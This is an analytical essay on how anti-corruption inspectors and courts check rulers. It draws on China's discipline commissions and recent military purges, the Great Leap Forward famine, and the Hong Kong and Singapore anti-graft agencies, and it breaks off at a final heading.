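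Corruption also reached the travelling teams. Dong Hong, a former deputy leader of central inspection teams, took bribes worth more than 460 million yuan over about two decades. He had inspected other people for years before he was caught, and in 2022 a court gave him a suspended death sentence.

The internal office works for the commission's leaders, so it cannot easily check them. As in the collusion model, that task falls to the ruler, which in this case is the central leadership.

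Critics of the 2018 law wanted someone outside the supervisory commissions to review their work. No court or prosecutor has to approve a detention. City and county commissions need permission from the commission above them, and a detainee who objects must complain to the commission holding him and then to the one above it. Prosecutors can send a weak case back and judges can exclude evidence obtained by torture, but only after the commission has finished its inquiry.

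The National Supervisory Commission formally answers to the national legislature, but this provides little outside control because its staff also work for the party commission and the party leads the legislature. Chen (2017), in *Reinforcing Leninist Means of Corruption Control in China*, points to the secrecy of internal investigations as another obstacle, since outsiders struggle even to study them.

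### The numbers in 2025 and 2026

The party's enforcers punished nearly one million people in 2025, the most in any year since Xi took power. IBTimes UK's *China's Fortune Teller Purge*, citing The Wall Street Journal for the figure, reports that the enforcers increasingly pursue disloyalty and improper personal conduct as well as bribery.

*前三季度全国纪检监察机关处分68万人 包括105名省部级及以上干部* (董 and 孙, 2026) gives the official figures for January to September 2026. The commissions received 3.506 million letters and other reports from the public, including 847,000 accusations. They dealt with 2.149 million leads, opened 800,000 cases and punished 680,000 people.

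| Rank | Cases opened | People punished |
|---|---|---|
| Province or ministry level and above | 73 | 105 |
| Bureau level | 4,203 | 3,680 |
| County level | 34,000 | 28,000 |
| Township level | 114,000 | 92,000 |

The party punished more people in the top rank than it opened cases against because some of the punishments came from cases opened earlier. Most of the 680,000 held no senior post. About 467,000 came from villages, companies and similar places, and another 89,000 were ordinary officials.

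Senior officials are so few that even a small number of cases among them can mean a higher risk than ordinary members face. In Lorentzen and Lu's sample, 8.4 percent of top provincial leaders fell within three years. By comparison, the party has about 100 million members, so even a million punishments a year amounts to roughly 1 percent.

Most of the penalties were mild. The commissions recorded 1.385 million uses of the party's "four forms" of discipline, which range from a warning talk to action over a suspected crime. Half were at the mildest level and 4.1 percent at the most severe. The commissions also opened cases against 29,000 people suspected of paying bribes, but sent only 3,020 of them to prosecutors.

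These totals measure how active the inspectors were but not how much corruption remained, because a rise in punishments could come from more wrongdoing, more inspectors or higher targets.

### The generals

The military has its own discipline commission, which works under the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi. The Central Military Commission had seven members when its current term began in 2022, and investigators have since removed most of them.

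On 17 October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the party and the military had expelled nine senior officers. The highest-ranking was He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. Another was Miao Hua, who had run the military's political department. The others were He Hongjun, Wang Xiubin, Lin Xiangyang, Qin Shutong, Yuan Huazhi, Wang Houbin and Wang Chunning.

Zhang Youxia, the other vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, were the next to be investigated. Both attended the central discipline commission's annual meeting of 12 to 14 January 2026, according to Shiv Nadar University's *Continuous Revolution*. The defence ministry announced the investigations later that month.

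In June 2026 six more generals lost their seats in the national legislature (Zhang, 2026, *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive*), as did the former party chief of Xinjiang and a senior financial regulator. On 28 August the state news agency reported that Zhang Youxia and Liu had been removed from the state's military commission. That left only two active members, including Xi, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026).

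The Politburo expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the party on 21 September. According to the official account, Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), the military's discipline body opened the inquiries with the approval of the Central Committee and the Central Military Commission. It found that the two men had formed cliques, been disloyal to the party, helped others win promotion and taken huge bribes. Their cases then went to military prosecutors. The Central Committee still had to confirm the expulsions at its next full meeting, held from 26 to 29 October. Mann counts 33 party expulsions on the meeting's final day in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026).

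General Zhang Shengmin, who led these investigations as head of the military's discipline commission, has benefited from them. He became a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission in October 2025, days after He Weidong's expulsion. By November 2026 he had also joined the Politburo, according to *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (Wright, 2026), which cites The New York Times. No public evidence suggests that he invented offences to earn these promotions, but outsiders cannot check because the party has not published the evidence against the generals.

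### Has the commission ever acted against Xi's wishes?

Some of the fallen generals had been close to Xi. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) describes Zhang Youxia as a close ally of Xi. He Weidong and Miao Hua had both served in Fujian, where Xi spent much of his early career. Ties to Xi evidently no longer guarantee that military officers are safe, if they ever did. Lorentzen and Lu left officers out of their study because so little was public about them.

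The fall of Xi's ally Zhang Youxia would be evidence of a check on Xi if Xi had tried to save him and failed. Xi wanted Zhang in the job in 2022, since he kept him on at 72, past the usual retirement age. But nothing public shows that Xi still wanted him there in January 2026. According to the official account, the Central Military Commission, which Xi chaired, approved the inquiry.

Investigators may have shown Xi evidence he would rather not have seen and persuaded him to give up generals he had promoted himself. That would make them useful to him and braver than most subordinates. Or Xi may have stopped trusting the generals and ordered investigators to find something against them. The public record fits both accounts, and in either case Xi could have refused to let the investigations go ahead.

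The central commission and its military counterpart are not known to have punished anyone Xi was trying to protect. Such a conflict might have taken place in private, but party rules would have required the investigators to get the leadership's approval before opening the case.

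## Whether inspectors report the ruler's own mistakes

China's discipline inspectors look for officials who have broken the rules, but a ruler can also do great harm with a rule that everybody obeys. An inspector who catches a county chief stealing the state's grain helps the ruler enforce policy. If the ruler has demanded more grain than the county can spare, the policy itself is the mistake, and the officials who carry it out most faithfully do the most damage.

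An inspector told to verify compliance is well placed to find theft, but he can make an excessive demand worse. Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes of grain and needs 80 for food and seed, so it can spare 20. The ruler believes it harvested 200 and demands 60. The village hands over 20. The inspector, like his Soviet counterparts, checks whether people have fulfilled their orders, so he records 40 tonnes as missing. He searches the houses and finds 5 tonnes, because people who fear hunger hide food. The ruler concludes that the other 35 are hidden too.

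The ruler should have learned almost nothing from the search. Suppose searchers would find some hidden grain in 95 percent of villages after a large harvest and in 90 percent after a small one. If the ruler had thought the two harvests equally likely, finding grain in a village should raise the probability he gives to a large harvest from 50 to about 51 percent. He would learn far more from having the crop weighed, but the inspector would then be checking the ruler's estimate instead of the village.

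### False harvests and real quotas

Something similar happened across China after Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958. The party merged farms into huge communes, fed villagers in canteens and moved millions of them into industry. Most estimates of the deaths in the famine that followed range from 16 million to more than 30 million.

Officials competed to report the harvests Mao hoped for. In Macheng county, more than 400 labourers transplanted ripe rice from other fields into a single plot to fake a record harvest. Yang Jisheng (2008), in *大躍進中的糧食問題*, a study of grain during the Great Leap Forward, recounts that over 70 of the 400 or so people living where the plot was later starved. The two officials in charge of agriculture told Mao that the 1958 harvest was about 425 million tonnes, even after the provinces had reduced the local claims. The government later put it at 200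 million.

Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, compared reported with actual grain output in 22 provinces. All 22 had exaggerated their output, Jilin by 13.4 percent and Shandong by 307.8 percent. Believing it had a surplus, the central government bought over a fifth more grain in 1958–59, though the harvest had barely grown, and cut the area sown with grain from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959.

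When villages failed to deliver enough grain, officials searched for hidden stocks. In January 1959 Zhao Ziyang, a party secretary in Guangdong, reported that meetings in one county had uncovered 35,000 tonnes of hidden grain and that the shortage there was an illusion. Mao circulated the report and commented that villages were concealing grain all over the country. He did see a fault in policy, because he thought the communes had taken too much property from the villages, and he gave some of it back. But Yang finds that he still did not believe the peasants were short of food.

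The searches were most destructive where the quota was impossible to meet. Huaidian commune, in the Xinyang prefecture of Henan province, harvested 5,955 tonnes in 1959, but its leaders reported 23,050. The county then demanded 6,000 tonnes, more than the whole crop. Officials collected 5,195 tonnes and spent eight months searching for the rest, beating more than 3,500 people. Between September 1959 and June 1960, a third of the commune's 36,691 people died.

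### What the central leadership heard

News of the hunger did reach Beijing. The table draws on Yang's article, his book *Tombstone*, and two other histories. Li Ruojian's *大饑荒形成過程中的體制失敗* (2008) examines why the state failed to stop the famine, and Gao Hua's *大饑荒與四清運動的起源* (2000) follows Mao's reactions to it.

| Date | What central leaders learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| April 1958 | Sixteen provinces reported food shortages by telephone | Circulated a summary |
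| July 1958 | Yunnan reported 26,000 deaths from swelling caused by malnutrition | In November, Mao wrote that the province had perhaps learned its lesson |
| January 1959 | Investigators confirmed that people were fleeing hunger in Guantao county, Shandong | Sent a warning to every commune |
| April 1959 | 25.17 million people in 15 provinces had no food | Mao told provincial leaders to deal with a "temporary" crisis |
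| March 1960 | Many people had starved in and around Tongwei county, Gansu | Endorsed a report that blamed counter-revolutionaries |
| 26 October 1960 | Hundreds of thousands had starved in Xinyang | Mao asked two colleagues to discuss it; an emergency directive followed eight days later |

These reports had got past officials who had good reason to stop them. Yunnan's health department investigated the swelling four times. The investigators knew or could have learned that hunger was the cause, but they diagnosed beriberi, the after-effects of influenza or a nerve disease. One of the doctors had already been labelled a "rightist" and did not dare contradict them in public. The Guantao case became known largely because starving people crossed into the neighbouring province of Hebei, whose leaders had no reason to protect Shandong's leaders.

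Mao sometimes asked for the truth. On 29 April 1959 he wrote to officials at every level, down to the leaders of village work teams, that pressure from above had caused many of the false reports. Sichuan's leaders told their subordinates to pass the letter on without changing course too sharply. Mao's new attitude lasted about three months, but local officials had to guess at the time how long it would last.

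### Lushan and the inspectors

In July 1959 the Chinese Communist Party's leaders met at Lushan, partly to correct the excesses of the Great Leap Forward. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, sent Mao a private letter that praised the Leap's achievements but criticised the exaggerated claims. Mao had the letter distributed and attacked it in a speech on 23 July. In August the Central Committee condemned Peng as the leader of an anti-party clique, and he soon lost his ministry. Li Rui, one of Mao's secretaries, who took notes at Lushan, wrote in *庐山会议实录* that the meeting brought class struggle into the party, up to the central leadership.

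Bad timing also ruined officials who were not at Lushan. On 15 July, the day after Peng wrote his letter, Huo Weide and other leaders in Gansu reported to Beijing that at least 2,200 people there had died of hunger. The party branded them an anti-party group. In Anhui that month, Zhang Kaifan, a provincial secretary, let the people of Wuwei county cook at home and farm small plots again. Mao denounced him by name. Li Ruojian thinks Mao might have listened to both men if they had acted a few months earlier.

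Cao Shuji's *知情、回避与服从* uses the minutes of the Wuwei county party committee to show that its leaders knew about the food shortages and the deaths, avoided discussing them and carried out their orders. The county had about 245,000 excess deaths, equal to a quarter of its population.

After Lushan, doubting the Leap was itself a breach of party discipline, and so a matter for the party's control commissions, the predecessors of today's discipline commissions. In January 1960 the CCP Central Committee approved criteria for identifying and disciplining "right-leaning opportunists" in central offices. In 1962 the party reviewed the campaign and found that it had labelled more than three million officials and members as such or singled them out for criticism.

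During the famine, this meant that inspectors were punishing people for reporting starvation, and an inspector who reported it truthfully would have been committing the same offence. A county official in Xinyang who wrote to the provincial committee about the starvation was disciplined with probation within the party. According to a participant whom Li Ruojian cites, the head of Henan's disciplinary body knew what was happening and did not report it truthfully.

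### Investigators in Xinyang

Xinyang, with about eight million people, was a showpiece of the Great Leap Forward. As deaths mounted in 1959, its leaders had post offices intercept letters about them, more than 12,000 in all. In one village, 20 of the 23 party members starved. The other three wrote to the provincial committee in their own blood, but a senior provincial official kept the letter and ordered an inquiry into it. When inspectors visited Guangshan county, officials locked up people who were too weak to move and made those who could still walk say there was enough food.

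Retired officials and soldiers from the area wrote directly to the central authorities in Beijing. The interior ministry sent someone to investigate, and the party's central control body then sent its own investigators. The South China Morning Post reports that the control body sent two officials in February 1960 and that by May they had found 700,000 deaths. Li Ruojian writes that the three-month inquiry found 1.05 million. These inspectors uncovered a catastrophe that the province had hidden. They did not depend on Henan's leaders, and they had come to find out what had happened to people there, not whether the prefecture had met its quota.

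Investigators' distance from the people they investigated mattered elsewhere too. In a village in Jimo county, Shandong, a county team counted 82 deaths and blamed most of them on age and illness. A provincial team arrived a month later, counted 159 and blamed most of them on hunger. But a senior team could also understate a disaster. After people in Zizhong county, Sichuan, wrote to Premier Zhou Enlai, a group of 20 provincial, prefectural and county officials admitted serious deaths but reported that the harvest had grown and production was basically good. The county's own history records 77,356 deaths that year, more than a tenth of the population.

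In June 1960 a joint central and provincial team explained how Xinyang had run out of food. The prefecture had harvested about 1.63 million tonnes of grain in 1959 but estimated 3.21 million. The state took roughly 500,000 tonnes, which was 16 percent of the estimate but 31 percent of the actual harvest. After seed and fodder were set aside, each person had 82 kilograms of unmilled grain for the year, enough for less than five months.

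That explanation attributed the error to the prefecture and the province, but the central leadership had made the same mistake on a larger scale. Following Mao's wishes, it planned to buy 55 million tonnes of grain in 1959–60 out of an expected harvest of 250 million, but the country produced less than 200 million.

Some investigators did not report the worst of what they saw. Xu Zirong, a deputy minister of public security, wept with his wife when he came home from Xinyang. Gao Hua writes that he did not dare speak about the visit on any formal occasion.

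### Who took the blame

The emergency directive of 3 November 1960 let peasants keep small private plots and raise a few animals. It kept the communal canteens, which Mao formally made optional only in mid-1961. The government began importing grain in January 1961. Fan and colleagues estimate that deaths fell from over ten million in 1960 to about two million in 1961, although villages kept less grain per person in 1961 than in any of the three previous years. This suggests that earlier relief could have saved many people.

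Inspectors' findings may have contributed to the change. The directive came soon after Mao read the October report on Xinyang, but *Tombstone* describes his response to that report as routine, and by then the whole economy was in trouble. Gao Hua gives more credit to head of state Liu Shaoqi and other senior leaders, who pushed the retreat further once Mao allowed it.

The official explanation still protected the policy. Xinyang's party committee claimed that landlords and other class enemies had seized power there. The party's Central South Bureau passed on the committee's report at the end of December 1960, and Mao commented on it. The next day, according to Xu Ming's *吳芝圃與河南大躍進運動* (1998), the Central Committee told other badly run communes to follow Xinyang's example. Officials then locked up large numbers of county and commune leaders and persecuted former landlords and their children,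 who had lost their land long ago. Some of the imprisoned officials had done terrible things, but punishing them as secret enemies of communism implied that loyal officials would have carried out the same policy safely.

Wu Zhipu, Henan's party leader, had told Mao that only 5 percent of the province's people were poorly provided for, and had turned down relief grain. He admitted giving Mao false figures, stepped down to second secretary in 1961 and moved the next year to a regional post in charge of culture and education. Lu Xianwen, who ran Xinyang, received a three-year sentence. Shortly before he died in 1993, Lu dictated a defence objecting to the term "Xinyang incident". His argument was self-serving, but he was right that people had starved in many other places too.

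Liu Shaoqi came closest to naming the real error. In 1961, and again at a large party conference in January 1962, he said the famine was three parts natural and seven parts man-made. That summer he told Mao that history would link both of them to the cannibalism. Mao asked what Liu would do after Mao's death, and soon revived the language of class struggle. As the party's second-ranking leader, Liu could say things that no inspector could, but he too fell from power a few years later, in the Cultural Revolution.

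### Ignorance or refusal

Fan and colleagues argue that the central government was largely unaware of how widespread the famine was until 1961. They infer what officials knew from how those officials handled grain. By 1959, provincial leaders were selling more grain back to the countryside where the famine was worse, but the central government did not take less grain from the worst-hit provinces until 1961.

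The weakness of this method is that a government that knew about the famine but refused to change its policy would have moved grain in the same way. Gao Hua thinks false reports misled Mao only a little, because Mao had many sources of information and wanted reports like Wu's to prove himself right. Li Ruojian takes a middle position and thinks the leaders knew people were starving but perhaps not how many.

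The evidence fits Li's view best. Mao had received the figure of 25 million people without food by April 1959, so he was not simply ignorant, though the scale of the deaths in Xinyang probably did surprise Beijing. Central officials also had some facts that no county could falsify. They knew that China exported a record 4.16 million tonnes of grain in 1959. In April 1960, at the hungriest time of year, the state held about 20 million tonnes, which Yang calculates could have fed 140 million people for a year. Some of that had to supply the cities, but Yang thinks half of it would have prevented the deaths.

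Soviet leaders had responded similarly during the famine of 1932 and 1933. When Roman Terekhov, a party secretary in Kharkiv, told Stalin that villagers were starving, Stalin reportedly called him a good storyteller and said he should join the Writers' Union. Stalin blamed sabotage, sent Molotov and Kaganovich to extract more grain, and in January 1933 ordered officials to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus in search of food. *The Years of Hunger* (2004), by R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, estimates that 5.5 to 6.5 million people died. It shows that the leadership did cut its grain quotas several times and send limited aid, but too late for most of the victims.

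### Automatic monitors and missing complaints

Researchers have since measured how much information Chinese officials keep from their superiors. Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied air pollution readings. City governments helped produce the readings and had an interest in keeping them low. From 2012 the central government installed monitors that automatically sent it their measurements. Cities switched on different days, so the researchers could compare readings from just before and just after each switch, when there was no reason to expect a sudden change in actual pollution.

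After the switch, reported levels of PM10, a measure of small airborne particles, immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution. Some of the gap may have come from poor equipment rather than cheating. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests the old figures had left them less protected than they wanted to be.

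Complaints are harder to automate because somebody has to decide which ones matter. For *Concealing Corruption* (2018), Pan and Chen obtained internal reports in which a Chinese monitoring agency summarised citizens' online complaints for higher officials. The agency seldom invented anything, but it tended to leave out corruption accusations involving lower officials or people tied to them by patronage. Superiors could have found the complaints on a public website, but they relied on the summaries to save themselves the trouble.

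Better instruments can help with this kind of concealment. They worked well for air pollution partly because the central leadership had decided to reduce it and a bad reading embarrassed a mayor, whereas an honest count of famine deaths in the autumn of 1959 would have embarrassed Mao. Gao Hua notes that after the Lushan conference, the internal bulletins for senior officials stopped carrying news of swelling and flight from the villages until February 1960, a period that included much of the worst winter in Xinyang.

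Accurate harvest figures would not have been enough to prevent famine in Xinyang. If the state had known the true harvest and still taken 16 percent of it, it would have collected about 250,000 tonnes less. Each person would have had 113 kilograms of grain instead of 82, enough for about six and a half months. To feed people until the next harvest, the leadership would have had to take much less grain or open the granaries, which in Henan held 1.25 million tonnes in June 1960.

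## What makes a ruler obey

The party inspectors who counted the dead in Xinyang in 1960 had no way to make Mao act on the number. A ruler can ignore a finding unless doing so would harm his interests, and that harm has to come from outside the court or inspectorate. He may obey because he expects to need independent judges after he loses power, because his allies may unite against him if he breaks the rules, or because someone outside his government may be able to punish him.

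### Judges as insurance

Politicians who might lose office have reason to want courts that the next government cannot control. Scholars call this the insurance theory, and they developed it mainly for democracies. A fallen dictator has more to fear than a defeated prime minister, because his successors may jail, exile or kill him. Under this theory, a ruler still in power also has reason to obey judgments he dislikes, since judges who give way to him will probably give way to his successor too.

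*The “Case” for Independent Courts* (Davis, 2024) tested the theory on authoritarian states between 1960 and 2010. It first estimated each regime's risk of collapse in a given year from the leader's age, the amount of civil violence and whether there was an economic crisis. Each additional ten years of the leader's age was associated with a risk about 17 percent higher, and each additional point on a ten-point scale of violence with a risk about 11 percent higher. The estimate for economic crises was too imprecise to be useful.

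Davis then compared this risk with a measure of judicial independence that runs from 0 to 1, using 2,212 yearly observations. Independence was 0.015 higher for each one-unit rise in risk, after adjusting for income, regime type, the age of the court and the leader's time in office. Models of this kind normally express risk as a multiple of an average. If Davis's model does too, courts were 0.015 more independent where the risk of collapse was twice the average than where it was average.

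That difference is small. Doubling a country's income per person was associated with a rise of about 0.026. The risk would double only with almost seven more points of civil violence, which is most of the scale.

Davis presents the estimate as a leader's own sense of danger, but the model predicts regime collapse. A leader can lose office without the regime collapsing, as Khrushchev did in the Soviet Union in 1964. The published model also has no separate term for each country, so it partly compares countries that differ in many other ways.

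Judges may also have produced the pattern themselves. The political scientist Gretchen Helmke found that Argentine Supreme Court judges ruled against governments that looked likely to fall, to distance themselves from those governments before new ones took power. Courts would then become more independent as the ruler's risk of losing power rose, even if he did all he could to prevent it.

Independent courts are useful to a ruler as insurance only if they protect him after he leaves office. In *The Provision of Insurance?*, Epperly (2022) studied leaders who left office between 1960 and 2004 and found that they were significantly more likely to escape punishment where courts were independent. The courts may not be the cause, since countries with gentler politics may both leave their judges alone and spare their former leaders.

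The theory also depends on the next ruler obeying the courts, and he needs his own reason to do so. If he feels secure, he can ignore a judgment that protects his predecessor. Judges whom a ruler has bullied for years may also be glad to see him put on trial after he leaves office.

### Weak rulers who want obedient judges

Fear of losing office can also make a ruler put more pressure on the courts. Popova (2012) argues in *Judges and Politicians* that this happens in regimes between established democracy and settled authoritarian rule, such as Russia and Ukraine after the Soviet collapse. A government that might lose the next election can use obedient judges to refuse permits for opposition rallies or prosecute the businessmen who fund the opposition's campaign. Parties in these countries often depend on one leader, so a ruling that takes him off the ballot can destroy his party.

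Strong governments need such rulings less. After Vladimir Putin's party won the 2003 parliamentary election, his government changed the registration law instead of fighting its opponents over registration in court.

Popova also argues that judges are no harder to pressure when the government is weak. A weak government may lack the votes to rewrite the law on courts, but it can still cut a court's budget or send tax inspectors after a judge. And it interferes in more cases, because it may see danger in a dispute over a town election that a secure government would ignore.

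An example shows when each theory should hold. Suppose a ruler has a 40 percent chance of losing office. Staying is worth 100 to him, and being punished after losing office is worth −100. Independent judges would cut his chance of punishment after a fall from 100 percent to 50 percent, so the expected value of his prospects with them is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40. Obedient judges would not protect him afterwards, but they could hurt his rivals now. If they cut his risk of losing office to 20 percent, his prospects are worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, and he prefers them. If they cut it only to 36 percent, his prospects are worth 28, and he prefers independent judges.

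The choice therefore depends on how much judges can do to keep the ruler in power. They can do a great deal against an opposition party but very little against a military coup. Most authoritarian leaders who fall are removed by coups or uprisings, so Davis and Popova could both be right about the rulers they mainly have in mind. Popova says that the argument stops applying once a regime becomes fully authoritarian.

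Insurance theory and Popova's theory do conflict over authoritarian states with contested elections, which Davis includes without separating them from the rest. Even there, a ruler might follow both theories at once, because most insurance theories concern constitutional courts, while Popova focuses on lower courts and ordinary trials. He could strengthen the constitutional court to protect himself after he leaves office and still telephone district judges to influence their rulings.

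Other researchers doubt that insurance explains much under authoritarian rule. In *Examining the Development of Judicial Independence*, Gibler, Randazzo and Reid used data on about 145 countries over 40 years and agreed with earlier work that the theory does not adequately explain judicial independence until a state democratises.

### Allies who can act together

Davis also found that courts in single-party regimes scored 0.065 higher than courts in regimes dominated by one person, where colleagues cannot restrain the leader. This difference is larger than the effect of risk, and it would make sense if rulers obey because the people around them can hurt them.

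Those people can punish the ruler for breaking a promise only if they know he has broken it. Boix and Svolik (2013) argue in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government* that secrecy makes this difficult to know, and that parties, legislatures and advisory councils help by letting a dictator's allies see what he is doing.

Suppose a ruler has promised half of the state's oil income to five allies, in equal shares. The income is 100 in a good year and 60 in a bad one, so he owes each ally 10 or 6. Good and bad years are equally common. This year he pays each ally 6 and says the income was low, but only he has seen the accounts. If the income was really 100, he has kept 20 that belonged to them.

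The allies think there is an even chance that the ruler is lying. Each would gain 20 by overthrowing a cheat but lose 30 by overthrowing an honest ruler, because that would wreck a working bargain. On average each would lose 5, so they do nothing.

Now suppose a council reads out the accounts in front of all five allies, and the income was 100. An ally who joins a rebellion still gains 20 if it succeeds and loses 40 if it fails, so joining makes sense only if the chance of success is above two thirds. An ally who had found out alone could not count on the others and might put the chance at 50 percent, in which case he would lose 10 on average by joining. After the meeting, each ally knows that the others know the income too. If that raises the chance to 90 percent, he would gain 14 on average. The ruler can work this out beforehand, so he pays what he owes.

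The council has no soldiers and gives no orders. It works because the allies were already strong enough to win if they rebelled together. If the ruler builds up a personal guard until even all five allies would win only 40 percent of the time, each ally who joins a rebellion loses 16 on average. The ruler can then steal openly, even if the council still meets and reads out true accounts. Boix and Svolik similarly conclude that institutions fail when the allies' threat to rebel is no longer credible.

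A court can do the same job as the council. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2022) describes a model by the economist Roger Myerson in which a ruler's agents can talk to one another through a court or parliament. When the ruler cheats one of them, the others find out and expect the same treatment. A judgment publicly identifies the rule he broke, so the agents have an obvious moment to act. Chile's junta had commanders who could act on such a judgment, but Egypt's president seems to have faced nobody who could do so when he packed his court.

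The judges may be unwilling to give that signal. Magaloni (2008) points out in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that courts and legislatures will serve the interests of whoever appoints them. On this account, a dictator's promises are more believable if he gives a political party control over appointments.

Giving anyone this much power is risky for the ruler, because allies who can punish him for breaking a rule can also overthrow him even when he has kept it. Meng and colleagues conclude that he will share power only if three conditions hold: his rivals can hurt him if he refuses, they are willing to leave him alone if he agrees, and he prefers a smaller share of power to a fight.

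### Rulers who start out weak

Rulers are most likely to meet those conditions when they have just taken office and have little support. Meng (2020) argues in *Why Do Leaders Institutionalize?* that weak newcomers accept real limits because they have no other way to keep powerful rivals loyal. The limits work by putting rivals into posts such as vice-president or defence minister, where they gain followers and resources of their own.

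*Accessing the State*, an earlier paper by Meng, sets out the argument as a bargain over two years. Suppose the state earns 100 a year and a rival has an 85 percent chance of overthrowing the ruler now. The winner would take both years' income, minus the tenth destroyed in the fighting, so rebellion is worth 0.85 × 180 = 153 to the rival.

The ruler can offer him at most 100 this year. He expects to be weaker next year, when his chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 90 percent and averages 45 percent. She will then pay him only enough to prevent a fight, which comes to 0.45 × 90 = 40.5 on average. The two payments add up to 140.5, so he rebels. She would promise him more for next year, but he knows she would not have to pay it.

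She can solve this by making him defence minister. In the model, the post guarantees him at least a 28 percent chance of winning next year. His average chance rises to about 59 percent, which raises next year's payment to 53 and brings the total to the 153 he needs. She keeps nothing this year and about 47 next year, compared with an average of 27 if she had fought.

A ruler who started with only a 50 percent chance of being overthrown could have bought the rival off with money and kept control of the ministry. Meng compares Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire, both independent since 1960. Ahmadou Ahidjo, Cameroon's first president, was unpopular and owed his rise to the French. He gave important posts to other politicians and in 1975 made Paul Biya prime minister and his legal successor. Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire was a hero of the independence movement. He often left the vice-presidency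 and the defence ministry empty, relied on French officials and ruled until he died in 1993. A coup removed his successor in 1999.

Ahidjo retired in 1982 and Biya took over, as the constitution provided. The two men then fell out, Ahidjo went into exile, and in 1984 a court sentenced him to death in his absence. Biya later commuted the sentence, but Ahidjo never came home. The succession rule transferred power to Biya but did not stop him from using it against Ahidjo.

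The model does not show what happens when a weak ruler grows strong, because it ends after two years and the ruler cannot take the ministry back. Meng notes that researchers have paid little attention to how leaders remove limits on themselves.

Some evidence comes from *Constraining Dictatorship* (Wescott, 2021), a review of Meng's book on 46 African countries. It reports that leaders usually adopted succession rules within their first year and seldom revoked them. Regimes with such rules and stable power-sharing lasted longer and had fewer coup attempts. Term limits mattered much less because they do not name an heir.

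A named heir has a personal reason to defend the rule that names him, but when a president abolishes a term limit, the only people who clearly lose are rivals who hoped to run. Biya had Cameroon's limit removed in 2008. China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, part of what Egorov and Sonin (2024) describe as the elimination of restrictions on the country's top leader. Xi Jinping had no designated successor who would have lost out from the change, and he has since removed most of the generals who served with him on the Central Military Commission.

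None of these limits is a court, but if they work as Meng thinks, a ruler should be most likely to obey a judgment against him early in his rule, while others still hold posts from which they can resist him, and less likely as he replaces them.

### Hong Kong: a governor who answered to London

A local ruler may obey because a higher authority can punish him. For much of the twentieth century, one party controlled the state governments of the American South and kept most Black citizens from voting. Meng and colleagues treat these states as authoritarian, but they were still subject to the US Constitution and the Supreme Court. When the Court struck down whites-only primaries in 1944, the consequences of open defiance would have been too severe for them.

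Hong Kong's governor was in a similar position. The British government appointed him and could recall him, and no voter in Hong Kong could remove him. In June 1973 Peter Godber, a senior police officer under investigation for unexplained wealth of more than four million Hong Kong dollars, fled to Britain. The police had been investigating corruption in their own force. A judge's inquiry found that young officers compared corruption to a bus, which they could board or run beside but should never stand in front of.

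In February 1974 the governor, Murray MacLehose, opened the Independent Commission Against Corruption. Its head reported directly to him, and the police had no control over it. The commission could search and arrest suspects, and the law already required officials to explain wealth beyond their salaries. Britain returned Godber for trial the next year, and a court sentenced him to four years in prison.

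The commission then turned to the groups of officers who collected and shared bribes. On 28 October 1977 thousands of police officers marched to their headquarters to protest. Dozens of them broke into the commission's offices and injured several of its staff. On 5 November MacLehose announced a partial amnesty. The commission would not normally pursue offences committed before 1 January 1977, unless it had already questioned the suspect or issued a warrant, or the crime was especially serious.

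Some officers demanded a complete amnesty. MacLehose refused, and on 7 November the Legislative Council passed an emergency law that let the police commissioner dismiss anyone who disobeyed an order. The revolt ended, but the commission had to drop dozens of investigations, and the public reported less corruption to it the following year.

The officers did what the allies in the oil example do. They were armed and organised, each could see that the others were angry, and the governor could not replace them all. In 1977 they used that strength to stop an inspectorate from enforcing the law, because they wanted to keep their money. Joint pressure of this kind makes a ruler respect whatever the people applying it want.

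London's part in the commission's survival is harder to establish. A governor who closed it would have had to justify the decision to the ministers who had appointed him. But MacLehose had created the commission and wanted it to succeed, so the events of 1977 do not show London making him obey a finding he disliked. The commission was a check on London's subordinates, including the governor, but it had no authority over London itself, which held the final power.

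China has held that position since 1997. In 2012 the commission opened an inquiry into Donald Tsang, then Hong Kong's chief executive, to whom its head reported. Prosecutors charged him in 2015, after he had stepped down. He served a prison sentence for misconduct before Hong Kong's highest court quashed the conviction in 2019. This is a rare example of inspectors investigating their own superior, whom Beijing could replace.

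### Singapore: a president who can say yes

Singapore's constitution gives an authority outside the prime minister's office, the president, some control over corruption inquiries. The People's Action Party has governed since 1959, and the Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau is part of the prime minister's office. Under a 1991 amendment, if the prime minister refuses to allow an inquiry into anyone, including the prime minister, the bureau's director can go ahead with the president's agreement. The president can also block the appointment or dismissal of a director.

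No publicly known case has tested it. When the director asked in July 2023 to investigate the transport minister, S. Iswaran, Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong agreed the next day. Iswaran went to prison in 2024. Prime ministers may consent because they know a refusal would not end the matter, or because they do not mind losing a minister who took gifts.

The rule would be hardest to use in the case it was made for, because an official who works in the prime minister's office would have to go over the prime minister's head, and the president would have to side with the official. The president could authorise an inquiry, but the attorney-general decides whether to prosecute. Voters elect the president, but strict rules limit who may stand, and every president elected so far had held high office under the People's Action Party.

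A president also needs information. Ong Teng Cheong, the first elected president, was responsible for protecting the state's reserves. When he asked for a list of what the government owned, officials told him that valuing the property would take one person 56 years. The governing party has also long held the two-thirds majority needed for most constitutional amendments, and in 2016 it changed the rules on who could become president.

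### Why the mainland had no equivalent

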